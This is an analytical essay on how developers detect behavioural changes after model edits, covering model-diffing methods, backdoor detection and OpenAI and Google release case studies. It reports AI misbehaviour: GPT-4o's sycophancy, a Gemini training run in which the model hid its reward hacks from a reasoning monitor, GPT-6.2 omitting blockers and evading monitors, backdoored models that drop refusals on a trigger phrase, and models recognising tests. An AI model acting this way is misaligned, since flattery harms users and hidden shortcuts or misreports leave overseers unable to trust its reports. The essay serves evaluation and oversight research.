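In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied how changing the system prompt affects the activations and outputs of 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They ran 100 ordinary queries under 20 system prompts and without one. For each layer, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among activation vectors and equals 1 when the pattern is unchanged. A prompt's depth is the share of layers in which CKA falls below 0.95. They measured the change in output by how little the wording of the responses overlapped between system prompts.

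Models with deeper changes also had larger changes in output, with a Spearman correlation of 0.76. Excluding prompts that dictated a format, which change the wording almost automatically, lowered the correlation to 0.65. The p-value for the lower correlation, 0.032, fits a sample of about 11 models, not 17.

Each point in this correlation is one model, averaged over all 20 prompts. The result suggests that some models respond more strongly to system prompts than others, but not that the deeper of two prompts will change a given model's answers more. Restoring the original activations in the most affected layers gives more direct evidence. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the answers to coding questions more than restoring the least affected layers did.

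Safety prompts changed only 7% of layers on average, compared with 50% for prompts that assigned a persona. Usama and Chang think this explains why users can so easily get around safety instructions. But the queries covered facts, reasoning and creative writing, where safety instructions rarely apply. Harmful requests would be a fairer test. The measure also doesn't show the direction of a change. A prompt that removed all restrictions produced almost the same profile across layers as prompts that imposed them (correlation 0.997).

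### Applying these results to weight edits

KL depends only on the outputs, not on how the developer changed them. The difference between the average and every-prompt rules therefore applies equally to fine-tuned models, as does the need for prompts on which the affected behaviour can appear.

The path length could also be used here. A researcher would move in a straight line from the old weights to the new ones and add up the Fisher length at several points between them. This would take more computation than measuring KL, so it isn't very practical as an audit. But it could help explain why the Fisher-weighted distance did poorly in the image classifier, where the networks are small enough to try it. If the path length predicted forgetting much better than that distance on the same old-task images, measuring sensitivity only at the old weights was a large part of the problem.

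Duan's predictors are harder to transfer to weight changes, because steering adds the same vector on every input, whereas a weight change $\Delta W$ adds $\Delta W h$, which depends on the input. The weight change closest to steering is a rank-1 LoRA, $\Delta W = ba^\top$, which always adds the direction $b$, but in an amount $a^\top h$ that varies with the input. A developer could check how crowded $b$ is, but would still need inputs to know how strongly it acts. Ordinary fine-tuning adds many such directions in many layers at once.

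The values of the prompt-based Fisher matrix don't transfer to weight edits, because a model can be insensitive to a change of wording and still be very sensitive to a small change in its weights.

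## Searching two models for differences nobody thought to test

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that the test suites companies run on new models cover only risks that someone has already imagined. In model diffing, researchers instead compare a model before and after a change, look for systematic differences, and only then name them. Although KL divergence registers any change in the outputs, it was of little use to two research groups that tried searching with it, and other methods worked better.

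### Comparing answers with a language model

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods that need only the models' answers. They sent both models 1,000 real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The first method relies on language models throughout:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, reads each pair of answers and lists how they differ.
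2. Software groups similar descriptions, ignoring which of the two models each one is about.
3. Gemini sums up each group as one testable hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
4. The software assigns the hypothesis to the model that most descriptions in the group were about, and drops the group if that majority is below 65%.

The second method applies a sparse autoencoder to Llama-3.3-70B's activations as Llama reads each prompt with its answer. Features that are active in many more of one model's answers than the other's become candidate differences, and Gemini describes them. Since the method doesn't need activations from the two models being compared, it also works on models whose activations aren't public.

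To check the hypotheses, a judge compared the two models' answers to 500 new prompts. It saw the answers in each pair in random order and did not know which model a hypothesis favoured. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge thought the hypothesis applied, and accuracy is how often it picked the predicted model on those prompts. Earlier work used a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A difference that shows on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that shows on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time.

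| Models compared | Difference found in the changed or newer model | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after training on risky financial advice | Shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| | Unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
| | Wrong or invented facts | Language model | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| | Harmful advice in simplified or overconfident form | Autoencoder | 96.5% | 17.2% |
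| Gemma-2-9B-it, before and after training to assume the user is a woman | Shorter answers | Language model | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| | Wrong or invented facts | Language model | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview versions | More tables | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| | More mathematical notation | Autoencoder | 78.7% | 18.8% |

The shorter answers and invented facts would be new to a developer who already knew about the bad financial advice. Qwen's average answer shrank from 496 tokens to 68, a change the autoencoder method missed. The perfect accuracy for harmful advice is less certain than it looks, because it is based on only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%).

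Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the language model described behaviour while the autoencoder often described symbols. For example, the language model reported tables where the autoencoder reported pipe and hyphen characters. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the change by counting tables, which appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Many of the other hypotheses about the two Gemini versions were weak. Average accuracy there was 63.4% for the language-model method and 72.3% for the autoencoder, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the hypotheses.

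Neither method found that Gemma had learned to assume the user is female. The model does assume this when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing the assumption. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of these prompts from each version of Gemma, and the assumption appeared in under 7% of either version's answers. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts showed no significant difference either. As with steering, the search can find a behaviour only on prompts that bring it out.

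### Ranking token positions by KL divergence

Kempf and colleagues also tried KL divergence as the search tool. One model answered the WildChat prompts, and both models then read those answers token by token. Each position $i$ received the score

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mathrm{KL}_i}{H_{1,i} + H_{2,i}},$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two models' next-token distributions. Entropy is near zero when a model is almost certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads out. Dividing by it favours positions where each model is sure of its choice and the choices differ. Kempf and colleagues estimated the KL from the 20 most probable tokens. At the highest-scoring positions they sampled 20 short continuations from each model, and asked a language model what differed.

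The search found mainly differences in formatting and small variations in wording. In one example, the preview version of Gemini opened a LaTeX formula with two dollar signs in all 20 continuations, while the stable version used one. In another, the preview version always started a list of anniversary messages with a Markdown heading, while the stable version always used bold text. In a third, both versions wrote headings, but the stable version wrote nearly the same one 18 times out of 20. Kempf and colleagues' search did not find any more interesting differences in behaviour.

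All three examples come from the two Gemini versions. The other methods also found mostly formatting and style differences between them, so there may have been little else to find. The Qwen model trained on risky advice would be a harder test for KL, because that pair is known to differ in a way that matters.

Still, the score itself favours formatting. The table compares two imaginary positions, each with only two possible tokens.

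| Choice | Original model | Edited model | Forward KL, nats | Sum of entropies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a formula with two dollar signs | 99% | 1% | 4.50 | 0.11 | 40 |
| Recommend a risky investment | 5% | 60% | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.8 |

The change in formatting scores 50 times as high as the change in advice. It would still rank higher without the division, because its KL is also larger. KL measures how far probabilities move, regardless of what the tokens mean. Formatting conventions tend to produce very high values because a model follows them almost without exception and a single token shows which convention it is following. Advice can begin in many ways, and two models that give different advice may both start with "You could consider".

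The choice of which model writes the text also matters. If the original model writes it, the edited model's new behaviour hardly ever appears, so the search can catch at most the token where that behaviour would have begun. Averaging KL over all positions would dilute rare changes, just as averaging over prompts does. Picking out the positions where KL peaks avoids the dilution but makes the important changes hard to find among the harmless ones.

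### Counting the tokens that an edit favours

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, also compare next-token predictions, but on text that has nothing to do with the edit. With their recommended settings, both models read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 random web pages, which gives 30,000 contexts. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary and every context $c$, they compute

$$\Delta_v(c) = \ell_1(v \mid c) - \ell_0(v \mid c),$$

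where $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ are the original and edited models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. They keep the 100 tokens with the largest increase in each context and count how often each token makes the list.

One test model for Diff Mining was Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned on invented documents containing false facts about baking. The logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. If the other logits stay the same, a rise of 2.94 makes an improbable token about 19 times as likely. If "cake" had a probability of one in a million in some context, it would rise to about 19 in a million, and the forward KL from this change would be about 0.000015 nats. A search for large KL would miss this, and a search restricted to the 20 most probable tokens would not include the word. Diff Mining finds it because the same small change recurs in almost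 every context.

The results depend heavily on how the differences are combined. When Kocher and colleagues ranked tokens by their mean or median logit difference, the results were noisy or empty, but counting how often each token's logit rose by any amount worked.

The Activation Difference Lens looks for revealing tokens in the average difference between two models' activations. It works less well when developers mix ordinary web text into the training data. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, up to two parts web text to one part baking documents. An AI agent built on GPT-5 also guessed the training topic better with Diff Mining's list of tokens.

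A harder test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that other researchers had trained on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the claims. One claim was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, and "chocolate" was among the listed tokens in 12.5% of contexts. The tokens it found depended on the text used. On multilingual text, the top token was "color", which matches a claim about colour words in Spanish answers, and on school maths problems the tokens included "odds", which matches a claim about how to write probabilities.

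A third is probably a generous count, because the person matching tokens to the 52 claims already had the list and counted words as general as "math" and "Tech" as matches. Running the same match on tokens from an unrelated model would show how many matches to expect by chance. A token also identifies only the subject of a claim. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" would know to look at the programming language, but not that the claim is about reward models penalising one particular feature of it.

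Developers usually know the topic of their own training data, so the useful tokens for them are the ones unrelated to it. Kocher and colleagues examined a model from an experiment designed to pass on a love of cats without mentioning them. "Cats" came first on the model's list, although its training data contained only number sequences. They also found that mixing web text into the training data of other models often boosted pornographic tokens. They suggest that earlier training had suppressed those tokens and that the web text brought them back.

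When an edit has several effects, a second version of the method groups tokens whose logits rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on both baking and Python comments, this version produced one group about baking, one about code, and one of word fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

These results don't prove that Diff Mining would beat the KL search on the same pair of models. Kocher and colleagues did not compare the two methods, and most of their test models had a strong planted topic, unlike the two Gemini versions. Diff Mining also needs both models to share a vocabulary, and it works best with the full list of logits, which companies rarely provide for closed models.

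Logit differences can also be used to generate text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposes sampling from the edited model after exaggerating the change, using the logits $\ell_1 + \alpha(\ell_1 - \ell_0)$. With $\alpha = 3$, the probability of the "cake" token, which had reached 19 in a million, would rise to about 11%. A rare behaviour can then show up within a few dozen samples, much as scaling up the weight change exposed hidden misalignment in the medical-advice models. But Kocher and colleagues point out that amplifying enough to bring out a very improbable token may also make the text incoherent.

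### Reading the strongest directions of the weight change

Parameter distance reduces the weight change to a single length, but the change also has a structure that researchers can read. In Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, the starting point is the singular value decomposition of each matrix's change:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

An input that points along $v_i$ makes the edited matrix add $u_i$ to its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. A simple case shows why the strongest terms might correspond to behaviours. If training keeps adjusting $W$ on one input vector $a$, every gradient step has the form $g a^\top$ for some vector $g$, so any number of steps adds up to a single term. Real training mixes many inputs, but a behaviour that it reinforces repeatedly should still leave a strong direction.

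Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer. They run ordinary conversations through the edited model and record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction. They then flag any later conversation with a similarity outside the recorded range for any direction. A harmless new conversation has a $2/n$ chance of having the highest or lowest similarity among $n$ conversations on a given direction, so with $t$ directions the false-alarm rate is at most $2t/n$. For a 7-billion-weight Llama model, with about 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations, this upper bound is about 5%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because the directions overlap.

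The method was tested on nine kinds of fine-tuned model that stop refusing harmful requests when a planted phrase appears in the prompt. It flagged at least 93% of conversations containing the phrase for eight of them and 67% for the ninth.

They also tried KL divergence on one of these models, and it gave no reliable signal of the planted behaviour. They compared the distribution of the reply's first token across three sets of prompts: harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the phrase. The KL was largest between the first two sets, but this reflected refusals that the developers wanted, which the model began with "Sorry". It was much smaller between harmless requests and harmful requests with the phrase, because the model often began its replies to both with "Sure".

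This experiment compared sets of prompts within one model, so it provides little evidence about KL between an original and an edited model. KL between this model and one trained without the planted behaviour would probably be large on harmful requests that contain the phrase, since one would begin "Sure" and the other "Sorry". But a tester would need to know the phrase to find this difference.

In another comparison, Zhong and Raghunathan measured how far each prompt's activations shifted between the base and fine-tuned models, and flagged the prompts with the largest shifts. In three of five models, this flagged ordinary harmful requests more often than requests with the phrase, because safety training had also shifted the activations. The size of a shift doesn't show what caused it. KL divergence has the same weakness, but measuring separate directions of change can avoid it.

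The directions come from the weights alone, but interpreting them requires text. To audit three public chat models, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each one. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten conversations sampled from each end of each direction. Emoji appeared in the summaries for 26 of Qwen2.5-7B's directions, two of Llama-3.1-8B's and one of OLMo-7B's. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Ranking the models by their number of emoji directions therefore put Qwen first correctly but reversed the other two. The check compared the chat models with one another, not with their own base models, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning changed each one.

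Many directions also mix unrelated topics, such as one of Llama's that covered Chinese politics, programming help and Japanese grammar. This fits the earlier finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that the strongest directions of a safety update affected both harmfulness and maths ability. However, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that keeping only the strongest direction of each matrix's change isolates planted behaviours, so a narrow edit may be easier to interpret than general chat training.

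Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for both models' activations, are another way to separate the effects of an edit. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that existing versions struggle with narrow fine-tuning, which changes the model only slightly. Their version prioritises directions that differ between the models, and it found features responsible for the trained behaviour across ten test models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends treating such features as leads that need rigorous checking.

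### One distance between two models' answers

Sometimes a developer only wants to know how different two models are overall. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, measure this from the text of the answers. They sent 10,000 benchmark questions to 32 models from six families and used an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector of 4,096 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. If $e_0(x)$ and $e_1(x)$ are the vectors for two models' answers to prompt $x$, the distance is

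$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|e_0(x_i) - e_1(x_i)\|_2.$$

Unlike KL, this method works for closed models and for models with different vocabularies. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family. The closest pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, were 6.8 apart, while GPT-2 was 88.5 from the others on average. The ranking of pairs hardly depended on the embedding model: three alternatives gave correlations of 0.92 to 0.93. A version that compares the individual tokens' vectors gave a correlation of 0.98.

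These are distances between released models, which can differ far more than a model does before and after one edit. For a small edit, random sampling becomes a problem. Qiao and colleagues used one answer per model and prompt, so even two identical models would usually be some distance apart. A developer can correct for this by sampling at least two answers from each model and computing, for each prompt,

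$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|Z_0 - Z_1\| - \mathbb{E}\|Z_0 - Z_0'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Z_1 - Z_1'\|,$$

where $Z_0$ and $Z_0'$ are vectors for two answers from the original model, and $Z_1$ and $Z_1'$ for two from the edited one. Statisticians call this the energy distance. It is zero only if both models produce the same distribution of vectors.

The distance shows how far apart two models are, but not what differs or why. Every embedding model marked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as an outlier, far from its own family, but the distances don't show the reason. Safe and unsafe answers to the same medical question may also lie close together, because they share a subject and most of their words. To find changes that don't show up in the average, a developer can sort the prompts by distance and read the pairs of answers that are farthest apart, or have a language model describe those pairs, as in the first method above.

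## Behavioural tests on production models at OpenAI and Google

Researchers who study edits can train hundreds of versions and inspect the weights. A company updating a product usually has one candidate that combines many changes, and it relies largely on behavioural tests to decide whether to release it. OpenAI and Google have published accounts of two product updates and one faulty training run. In one update, the scored tests missed the side effect, although some expert testers sensed a problem. In the other, the tests detected a side effect before release.

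### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what changed in the update, which was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI's earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too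 much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then combines them. Each of April's changes had looked beneficial alone, but in ideal training with a KL penalty, combining rewards multiplies their effects on the odds of an answer. As an invented example, suppose a model flatters users in 1% of its answers, and each of three changes multiplies the odds of flattery by 4.5. One change raises the rate to 4.3%, two to 17% and all three to 48%. On 100 test prompts, a single change would raise the expected number of flattering answers from one to about four. Testers could easily dismiss that increase as chance, so the combined model needs its own tests.

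OpenAI did test the combined model, in several ways:

| Check | Result before release | Could it reveal sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good | Hardly, since none tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Hardly, since people may approve of flattery |
| Expert testers talking to the model | Some felt that it was slightly off | Yes, but they complained of tone and style |

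The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI researchers were also working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The company had to weigh good scores against some testers' vague unease. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a particularly poor check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had just begun to reward. Training on approval should raise approval whether the answers get better or only more flattering. If a sycophantic model is at least as likely as a balanced one to do well in such a trial, a good result is no evidence that the model is balanced.

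A modest sycophancy test would probably have caught the problem. In the fine-tuning experiments of Mukherjee and colleagues, sycophancy was about as strong on other topics as on the trained one, so the test's topic might not have mattered much. But they tested only whether a model agrees with the user's beliefs. A test made up of questions with a wrong answer attached might have missed a model that encourages an angry user to act rashly.

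KL divergence would have been harder to interpret. OpenAI meant the update to change the model's default personality, so a substantial KL on ordinary conversations was to be expected. KL might still have helped check OpenAI's assumption that the update would be fairly subtle, which was why OpenAI did not announce it in advance. An automated search for unknown differences, like the one in which Gemini compares pairs of answers, might have identified what the testers had noticed.

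After the release, OpenAI spent two days watching early use, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and the next day it started restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good. It planned to offer an optional early test with volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. The sycophancy tests protect against a repeat of the failure. The promise about qualitative evidence is more general, because a tester can notice a change that nobody has written a test for, but it is harder to keep because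 some tester will probably dislike almost any update.

### A penalty on what a model writes in its reasoning

OpenAI had no score for the behaviour that went wrong in GPT-4o, whereas Google had a score for the behaviour that went wrong in its own model, but the score improved while the behaviour got worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of getting a high score without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

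*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, hacking-related words in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features of its solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

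The three figures can't all be counts of the same thing. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 36.4% is exact. The table shows what must have happened if either of the other two figures is also an exact count.

| | Start | End, if all shortcuts rose by 26% | End, if mentioned shortcuts fell by 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 | 54 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | 35 |
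| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 | 20 |

If shortcuts rose by 26%, the number that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, which doesn't explain most of the drop in hacking-related words. The model may have used fewer such words for each shortcut, or stopped discussing shortcuts that it decided against. If the number of mentioned shortcuts instead fell by 61%, then shortcuts became less common overall, and the solution features are a poor measure of how common they are. The number of unmentioned shortcuts rose in both cases, roughly fourfold in the first and by about three-quarters in the second.

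A developer who searched the reasoning for words about hacking would have reported a large improvement. A monitor that catches every shortcut the model admits to would have caught 89% of all shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. The penalty acted on the text such a monitor reads, so training could lower the monitor's score by changing only the wording. Similarly, when Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 20 internal features, misalignment came back through other features.

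In a comparable run, Google first hid the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking then stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. It is weaker evidence about the shortcuts themselves, because a model may find more of them as RL continues, with or without this mistake. The affected run was also small and did not lead to a production model. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

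KL divergence would not have shown whether the model had stopped planning shortcuts or only stopped mentioning them, because either change can move its reasoning far from the original. To tell them apart, evaluators need a test of the finished work that doesn't depend on the model's account of it, such as running its program on cases the model has never seen.

### GPT-6.2 and the obstacles it left out

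In November 2026, OpenAI's tests found a regression in two new models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares them with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", so the company was already looking for this kind of omission.

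With a broad suite, some scores will get worse by chance. If a company runs 40 tests on two equally good models and counts any difference that would arise by chance 5% of the time, it should expect about two false alarms, about one of which would make the new model look worse. But the two tests that got worse here concern the same behaviour, which would rarely happen by chance. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. These instructions don't change the models' weights, so a company that builds its own agent on the models may have to write similar ones.

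The suite also found other regressions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, reports that OpenAI saw that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects mostly negative reactions to the model after its release, though not from a random sample of users. Users found that Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what they want and does more than they ask. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company has more to do to make the models pleasant to work with. Mowshowitz also suspects that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If so, scores from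 LLM judges overstate how well it serves people, much as user ratings overstated the quality of GPT-4o.

### When the model recognises a test

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it was being tested. The level scores may therefore overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use, because a model that detects a test may behave better during it.

Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of the test prompts as tests. Let $f_r$ be its failure rate on those and $f_u$ its failure rate on the rest. The measured rate is

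$$f_{\text{test}} = a f_r + (1-a) f_u.$$

If the model never fails when it recognises a test, and never mistakes real use for a test, then its failure rate in real use is $f_{\text{test}}/(1-a)$.

Published values of $a$ vary a lot. The trade site Forkast reports that the safety lab Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol voicing awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. With $a$ at 16%, a real failure rate of 5% would be measured as 4.2%. If the next model recognised 43% of the tests and had the same measured rate, its real failure rate would be 7.4%, about one and a half times as high.

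That correction assumes that recognition is unrelated to the content of the prompt. A model may recognise the tests that tempt it to misbehave, because they look the most contrived. The unrecognised tests would then be the harmless ones, and no formula could recover the real rate of misbehaviour from them. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, so the published rates of recognition are lower limits. Mowshowitz says that GPT-6 Astra did this, and expects test results to become more misleading over time. On that view, unchanged scores in a newer model are a reason for concern. OpenAI lists awareness of evaluations among the limits on what its alignment results show about other situations.

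### What zero failures can prove

Even if a model behaves identically in tests and in real use, a clean result leaves room for rare failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Any rate for which this chance is below 5% would be hard to reconcile with a clean result. The limit is therefore where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

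With 95% confidence, zero failures in 500 tests means a failure rate below about 0.6%. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7.

Even a 0.6% failure rate produces many failures in a widely used product. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had sent just one message a week, that rate would have meant 3 million failures a week. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure.

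The rule has three conditions, and real tests often break them.

- The tests must be independent. If a tester samples ten answers to each of 50 prompts, and the model fails either always or never on a given prompt, the 500 tests count as only 50. The limit is then about 6%.
- The judge must notice every failure. If it notices only half, the limit doubles.
- The test prompts must come from the same population as the prompts of interest. A clean result on short questions gives no limit for long conversations.

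The rule is also a poor way to compare a model before and after an edit. Both versions could pass all 500 tests even if the edit raised the failure rate from one in a million to one in a thousand.

### Forecasting behaviours too rare to see

Pass-or-fail results discard useful information, because a prompt that almost produced a harmful answer counts the same as one that never would. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) keep that information by estimating each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the target behaviour in response. For a specific harmful text, they can compute this from the token probabilities, even when the text is far too unlikely to appear in samples. For broader behaviours, they estimate it by sampling many answers.

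They then look at how the largest elicitation probability among the prompts grows as the number of prompts increases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests a simple pattern. If $p_{\max}(n)$ is the typical largest probability among $n$ prompts, then for large $n$

$$-\log p_{\max}(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

with constants $C$ and $k$ that a researcher fits to the highest values in the test set. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p_{\max}$ by the same factor. Here is an invented example in which that factor is 0.75:

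| Number of prompts | Largest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures, and the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. According to the forecast, a million prompts would probably include one on which the model fails about once in 340 attempts, so a user who kept retrying that prompt would eventually get a failure.

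Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same population as the tested ones and that the pattern seen in testing continues. It would not predict a behaviour that depends on a cue missing from the test set, like the Python-string prompt that brought out misalignment in GPT-4o after training on mixed data.

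Elicitation probabilities are well suited to comparing two versions of a model. Suppose an edit raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in 100 million to one in 100,000 on every prompt. Both versions would probably pass all of 500 tests, and reverse KL on each prompt is only about 0.00006 nats if nothing else changes. But computing the elicitation probability of the harmful text would show the thousandfold increase directly.

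### Replaying real conversations

Both the 3/n rule and these forecasts need test prompts that resemble real use, and the most direct source is users' actual conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes Deployment Simulation, a method in which a candidate model continues conversations that users had with an earlier model. OpenAI researchers then estimate how often each kind of bad behaviour would occur after release, and later compare these estimates with the actual rates.

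OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with its models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4, after removing identifying details and excluding users who don't share their data for improving models. It tracked 20 categories of undesired behaviour, including lying about tools. When a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

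The researchers also compared the simulation's errors with those of two simpler forecasts. Where rates had changed by a factor of more than 1.5, the simulation was closer to the true rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of 11 categories, and closer than the rate from a set of deliberately challenging prompts in 4 of 4. These samples are small, and a method no better than the previous rate would be closer in at least 8 of 11 categories about 11% of the time. The choice of categories also favours the simulation, because the previous rate is bound to be wrong wherever the rate has changed a lot. For behaviours that stay about as common as before, the simulation may not improve on the previous rate.

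Models are less likely to recognise a replayed conversation as a test. The candidate model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in the simulation as in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations. Conversations in which the model uses tools are harder to replay, because someone has to simulate what a search engine or file system would have returned. Outside researchers can instead replay conversations from public chat datasets, which still gave informative estimates of how often behaviours occur in real use.

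Real conversations are mostly harmless, so detecting rare failures takes very large samples. OpenAI used conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking to estimate that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 outputs. A tester would need roughly 170,000 conversations from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold increase in that rate. For behaviours much rarer than this, chosen prompts and elicitation probabilities are more practical.

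The count of failures also depends on how many the monitor catches. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. If, for example, the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 60% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean about two-thirds as much serious misbehaviour. To estimate the monitor's catch rate for each model, a tester could plant known violations in both models' records and count how many the monitor finds.

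Replaying ordinary conversations would have given OpenAI a good chance of noticing GPT-4o's sycophancy, if someone had listed sycophancy as a category or read the answers for anything unusual. It would have revealed less about how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which OpenAI admitted in its first post that it had neglected. The user's earlier messages in a replayed conversation are replies to the old model, and a user who has been flattered for a week may write quite different ones.
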